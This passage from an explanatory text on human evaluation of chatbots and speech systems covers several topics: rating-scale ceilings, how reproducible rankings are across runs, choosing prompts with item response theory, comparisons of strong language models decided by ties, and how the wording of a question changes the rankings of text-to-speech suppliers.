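The statement about obviously talking to a chatbot did worst. Participants already knew from the instructions that their partners were chatbots, and most agreed strongly with the statement. With the scale reversed so that higher was better, average scores in the first run were only 15 to 36 out of 100. Because all the chatbots scored near the bottom, small differences decided their ranking, and the one that came first in one run came fourth in the other.

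The correlation of 0.969 is also partly due to the choice of systems. In the first run, six chatbots scored clearly above average overall and four scored below, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Within those groups, the order changed between the runs. When the researchers tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% level, the results of the two runs matched 82% of the time.

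A run cost no more than $250, or $25 per chatbot, largely because the pay was low. Participants received $0.99 for six conversations that took about 40 minutes in total. The first run took roughly 170 hours of their time, which would cost about $2,500 at $15 an hour.

### Choosing prompts that reveal a difference

A team can also reduce the number of ratings by choosing better test material. Sedoc and Ungar used item response theory to estimate how informative each prompt is. In a simplified version of their model, the probability that chatbot B beats chatbot A on prompt $j$ is

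$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how much better B is than A, and $b_j$ is how far ahead B must be to have an even chance of winning on that prompt. The discrimination $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the result changes with the difference in quality. The full model predicts the net score from several raters, usually three, instead of a single win.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 and $b_j$ is 0. On a prompt with a discrimination of 2, B wins 73% of the time, and about 35 judgements are enough to detect its lead. On a prompt with a discrimination of 0.5, B wins only 56% of the time, and detecting its lead takes about 500 judgements.

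Sedoc and Ungar tested the approach on 200 prompts. They used 19 comparisons between chatbots to choose the most informative prompts and a twentieth to check the choice. The best 100 prompts gave as precise an estimate as all 200, and 100 random prompts did worse. In another set, they cut the number of prompts from 1,000 to 150 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The most informative prompts depended on how good the chatbots were, and were usually not the hardest. Telling a chatbot a name and then asking for it could separate weak chatbots. Two stronger ones might both pass, so separating them would take a question like "what is the purpose of being intelligent ?" A prompt such as "Not really", with no earlier conversation, was not very informative because so many replies would be acceptable.

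If the prompts selected this way all test memory, the ratings will separate chatbots with good memories from those with bad ones, but the win rate won't show how often people would prefer each chatbot in ordinary use. A team could use the selected prompts to detect a difference and a random sample of real conversations to measure how much it matters.

### Do these questions still separate strong systems?

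An overall question can still identify a favourite among much stronger text models. In Petrova and colleagues' comparison of 28 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best on "Overall Winner". But many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, even with about 24,000 comparisons. That averages only 63 comparisons for each of the 378 possible pairs. The researchers used a statistical model to combine evidence across pairs and an algorithm to choose the match-ups whose outcomes were most uncertain.

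Ties meant that some questions needed many more comparisons. To get 194 decisive answers, a team would need about 216 comparisons for the overall winner, where 10% of answers were ties, but about 550 for trust, ethics and safety, where 65% were ties. This assumes that the better model wins 60% of the decisive answers on both questions.

Strong systems can also differ too little for people to notice. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose between conversations that a language model had scored for empathy. When the scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scored conversation only 51% of the time, and they chose it more often as the gap widened. More ratings might confirm a 51% preference, but few users would notice the difference.

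For voice assistants, results depend on which question researchers ask. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial text-to-speech systems in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. They randomly assigned listeners to one of two questions about the same pairs of recordings: "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" or "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" The words in each pair were identical, so listeners could judge only the voice and delivery.

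Against recordings of human actors, the systems won 19% of the time on the first question and 36% on the second. The most preferred system, from Cartesia, won 49% on preference, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so that question could not separate it from the actors. The question about sounding like a real person still did.

The ranking of the systems also changed with the question. Deepgram's chance of being chosen over an average system was 55% for human-likeness and 40% for preference, while Google's was 33% for human-likeness and 49% for preference. A team could therefore choose a different supplier depending on which quality it asked about. Because the two questions cover different qualities, this isn't evidence that two wordings for the same quality would reverse a ranking.

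Some rating scales for voice can also still tell systems apart. In *MultiVox* (2025), ten expert annotators rated naturalness from 1 to 5. Human recordings averaged 4.5, while two speech systems averaged 3.3 and 2.1. The questions required the speaker to convey something beyond the words, such as an emotion, which probably made the systems' weaknesses easier to hear.

The wording of a scale can also create a ceiling. *InteractiveOmni* (2025) defines a 4 for speech quality as "Basically indistinguishable from human but not perfect" and a 5 as "Perfect and indistinguishable from human". Once a voice passes for human, only the other parts of the definitions, such as emotional richness, can separate the top two scores. A separate question about expressiveness would make this difference clearer to raters and readers.

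The voice study also shows that more ratings can't make up for testing too few voices. Each of the six systems offered several voices, and the variation among a system's voices was about three-quarters as large as the variation between systems. A team that tested one voice from each of two systems could collect thousands of ratings and still not know which system was better, because extra listeners would only make the comparison of those two voices more precise.
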